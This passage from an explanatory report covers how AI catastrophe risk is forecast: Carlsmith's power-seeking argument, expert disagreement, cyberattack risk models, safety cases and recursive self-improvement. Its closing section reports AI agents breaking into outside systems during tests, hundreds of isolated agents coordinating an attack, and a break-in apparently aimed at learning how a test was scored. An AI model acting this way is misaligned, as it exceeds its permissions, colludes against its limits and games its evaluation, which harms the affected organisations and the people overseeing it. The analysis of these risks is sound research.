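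| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 20–90% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1–80% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with an impact of, say, over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 10–90% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5–95% |
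| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 50–98% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%. He called the estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Raising only the two 40% figures to 60% is enough to bring the product to about 12%.

Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who put premise 3, on how hard it is to build safe systems, at 0.1% and premise 5, on whether people could correct a failure, at 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other four figures, his estimate would have been 0.7%, or 32,000 times as high. He and Carlsmith could therefore discuss these two premises and skip most of the argument.

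Some reviewers objected that multiplying the probabilities of six stages pushes the estimate down. Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He attributed the difference partly to this "multiple-stage fallacy" in a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Nate Soares agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that figure was much too low. He preferred to ask how many things must go right for humanity to survive.

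His alternative has the opposite bias. Suppose survival requires six things, and a cautious forecaster gives each a 90% chance. The chance of survival is then 53% and the chance of catastrophe 47%, so reluctance to write 99% has raised the estimated risk. A forecaster can do the calculation both ways and check that the chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it add up to 100%. If they don't, the estimate for at least one step should be reconsidered.

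The six premises also cover only one way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, estimated a 30% chance of catastrophe through Carlsmith's premises, but a 35 to 40% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way.

### A 250-fold disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the disagreement would shrink if people heard each other's arguments. They brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term political and economic questions. At the start, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1% among the sceptics and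 25% among the concerned participants.

After weeks of discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluation group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

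The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon the harm could come and how severe it would be. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and thought that a claim of catastrophe needed unusually strong evidence. The concerned participants thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected people to control systems more capable than themselves.

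A report should print both medians, 0.1% and 25%, along with the reasons for each, as with the three grid experts. A single combined figure would depend heavily on the averaging method, since the arithmetic mean is about 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds gives only 1.8%.

### From test scores to cyberattack losses

A forecaster can get closer to data by choosing a harm that already happens. Criminals were breaking into computers long before AI could help them, so there is a record from which to start. Murray and colleagues, who work mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, base their method on this. It has six steps:

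1. Choose a set of scenarios that represent the risk.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these factors without AI, using past data.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could pass a given test.
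6. Combine the answers in a simulation of the total yearly damage.

Suppose ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 12 groups, 25 attempts, 8% and $1.2 million, the damage is $28.8 million. The total has nearly tripled although no factor rose by more than 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

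*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It splits the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results over many runs therefore reflect the experts' disagreement, and no run combines one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage.

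Collecting expert estimates takes so long that the researchers used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion under the IDEA protocol. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used estimates from language models simulating five invented security experts.

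### How good were the estimates?

Nobody knows the right answers, so the researchers could not score the experts for accuracy. They checked whether each expert's ranges were wider when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect from people who know that their colleagues disagree. A correlation of 1 would mean that width rose in step with distance. The nine experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

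Some experts gave ranges that hardly reflected how far their answers were from the rest of the group's. This is a reason to ask them for an explanation, but not to discard their estimates, because an expert who has noticed something the others missed should be both confident and far from the group. Murray and colleagues also point out that the whole group could be wrong.

The experts made simpler mistakes too. One estimated the risk with AI at a third of the risk without it, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. In an earlier check of the baselines, the researchers sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but he was only one person, and he was judging existing kinds of attack, where he could draw on experience.

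The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because one language model played all five.

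In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI systems of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. These results look like errors. They arose partly because the simulated experts predicted that clumsy AI tools would get in the attackers' way. But the simulated experts also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. A long upper tail raises a range's average, so cutting it off lowers the expected damage even if the best guess stays the same.

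The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The comparisons between factors may be more useful, although in eight of the nine scenarios they are based on answers from simulated experts. A single human specialist reviewed those answers for implausible values.

### What happens when the baseline is zero

The method needs a baseline, which an unobserved mechanism often lacks. Murray and colleagues use the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If no amateur has ever tried, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero, so someone has to invent an absolute number. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach, and the methodology paper notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no comparable baseline.

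The choice of scenarios makes the problem worse, because the researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past. They defend this for forecasts of about twelve months, since new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period. Over ten years, the same rule would exclude many of the mechanisms that most need attention. They also left out the term that engineers normally add for unmodelled routes to the harm, which amounts to setting the risk from those routes to zero. A careful label for the forecast would therefore be "yearly damage from nine known kinds of attack" rather than "yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks".

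After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reading many of the results of AI risk models as lower bounds, because the models usually cover only part of the risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but the company needs an upper bound to show that a system is safe enough to release.

Another difficulty is that the steps in a model can depend on each other. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the probabilities of success at these two steps rise together. A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be linked, and one with ten has 45. Experts would struggle to estimate so many links. Most current models assume there are none, so adding detail can make a forecast less reliable even when each detail is correct.

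Jackson and colleagues also think it is circular to use language models to estimate the risks from language models. A more capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and distort its answers. They would still allow simulated experts, since human ones are scarce, but they want people to check the simulated experts' answers.

Validation is the hardest problem because the catastrophes in these models have not occurred, and the aim is to prevent them. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with records of floods. The workshop's partial remedies include testing single steps in controlled trials, such as measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first. Jackson and colleagues would also record the evidence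 and confidence behind every assumption, and revise each model at fixed dates and whenever something relevant happens, such as the release of a much more capable system. Several of them also worked on the cyberattack models, so some of the problems they describe are in their own work.

### Confidence in a claim that a system is safe

AI companies increasingly support their decisions with a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined how confident anyone could be in such an argument, taking as their example the claim that a system was not capable enough to be dangerous in cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, though trying to do so improved the argument.

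If a safety case depends on 20 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 82%. Raising that to 99% would require about 99.95% for each claim. If the claims are not independent, the chance that all 20 are true could be anywhere from 80% to 99%, depending on how they are linked. Murray and colleagues warn that simple ways of combining the claims often assume independence without good reason.

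An unobserved mechanism usually casts doubt on one claim, that the developers have found all the important hazards. No test result can establish that claim directly. Barrett and colleagues propose a way to decide which possible flaws in an argument to investigate first, and a reviewer could use it to prioritize a mechanism that has been named but not observed. High confidence in the other 19 claims would not make up for leaving the mechanism out.

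### AI research that speeds itself up

AI systems that can do AI research can help build better systems, which do the research even faster. This mechanism has an unusually large effect on forecasts about AI. In its strongest version, the process continues without additional computer chips or human help until the systems far exceed human ability.

| Step | What people have observed | What nobody has observed |
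|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does a growing share of AI research | Companies report rapid growth in 2026 | AI running a whole research programme |
| 2. This makes AI progress faster | Faster coding, with disputed effects on progress | A clear speed-up that more chips and staff cannot explain |
| 3. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner | Nothing outside models | Any such loop sustaining itself |
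| 4. The loop runs far past human ability | Nothing outside models | Where it would stop |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, included the loop in *AI 2027* (2025). Its forecasts used the "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. In one version, the group assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date.

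That assumption can overwhelm the data. This is how long it would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, from different starting points:

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 68 months | 33 months |
| 1 second | 92 months | 36 months |

In the last column, a starting point 3,600 times worse delays the result by only nine months. The pseudonymous critic titotal made this objection in 2025 and added that the forecasters had little evidence for the shape of the curve. The group did acknowledge some of its uncertainty by publishing an overall forecast beside the model's output to allow for things the model left out. Its next model, in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because the forecasters now expected less help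 from partly automated research, though the loop itself remained unobserved.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, made the crucial assumption easier to see. Its researchers ask how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles, and call the answer r. If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much of it, each doubling takes

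2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 11% less time, and the loop accelerates. At r = 0.8 each takes 19% longer, and it fades. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6, a range that includes both outcomes. They estimated a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both figures assume that AI has already automated the research completely. Anyone who quotes the 60% without that condition is quoting a different forecast.

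Past data cannot yet show whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, because humans did the past research and had more chips every year. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question using records from four AI companies and got opposite answers with two reasonable models. If chips are the bottleneck, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

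The evidence for step 1 has grown quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work that Claude leads does not measure how fast the work is going. People also judge speed badly. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation organisation METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is still a reason to be cautious about relying on staff surveys.

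Outside checks are less dramatic. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes giving AI agents the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A September 2026 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a further acceleration. This steady trend is only weak evidence against the loop, which may not start until automation is nearly complete.

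On the IPCC grid, step 1 now deserves at least medium confidence, step 2 low, and steps 3 and 4 very low. A forecast should therefore give its date or probability with and without the loop, and state the value of r it used. Faster progress at a company whose chips and research staff have stayed about the same would be a useful sign of the loop. If the company had just doubled both, the speedup would be weak evidence because the added chips and staff could explain it.

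### Agents that left their authorised scope

For years, the worry that AI agents would exceed their permissions rested on theory and small experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

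Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, by Anthropic's account, its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Some of those breaches may be better evidence about the tests than about the models. The UK AI Security Institute has since measured how often such behaviour occurs under controlled conditions, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In a simulated network with some safeguards switched off, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

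These events confirm some steps of the chain that worries Carlsmith and leave others where they were:

| Step | What people have observed | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents act outside their authorised scope | Real break-ins during tests, and measured rates in simulation | A reliable rate for ordinary use |
| 2. They gain access or resources as a means to an end | A break-in that seemed meant mainly to reveal how a test was scored | A lasting attempt to gain power over people |
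| 3. They work together against the limits on them | Hundreds of agents in one attack | Cooperation that survives a shutdown |
| 4. People cannot stop them | A delay of about a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | Agents that stay out of control after people find them |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | Nothing | Any part of this |

Step 2 is the most open to argument. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring. They may have been doing on a small scale what Carlsmith describes, gaining access they had not been given because it helped with their task, or they may have been cheating on a test with no aim beyond it. The break-in fits both readings. Either way, it does not fulfil Carlsmith's fourth premise, which he illustrates with deployed systems causing a trillion dollars of damage.

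How far a forecast should move depends on what the forecaster expected. Suppose a concerned forecaster gave steps 1 and 3 together a 90% chance of happening and put the overall risk at 25%, while a sceptic gave them 20% and put the overall risk at 0.1%. If both steps happen and nothing else changes, the concerned forecaster's estimate rises to about 28% and the sceptic's to 0.5%. The ratio between the estimates falls from 250 to about 56, although the difference in percentage points widens slightly.

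A frightening incident may also lead people to take more care. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The chance of step 4 should fall if companies keep responding like this, and rise if they go back to their usual practice while each new model exceeds its scope more often than the last.

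"AI agents exceed their authorised scope" is no longer an unobserved mechanism, so a forecaster can now begin counting cases, using a fixed definition and recording how many agents were running. "AI agents permanently escape human control" remains unobserved, and any estimate of its likelihood warrants very low confidence. The sign to watch for is an agent that regains access after its operators have found it and shut it down.
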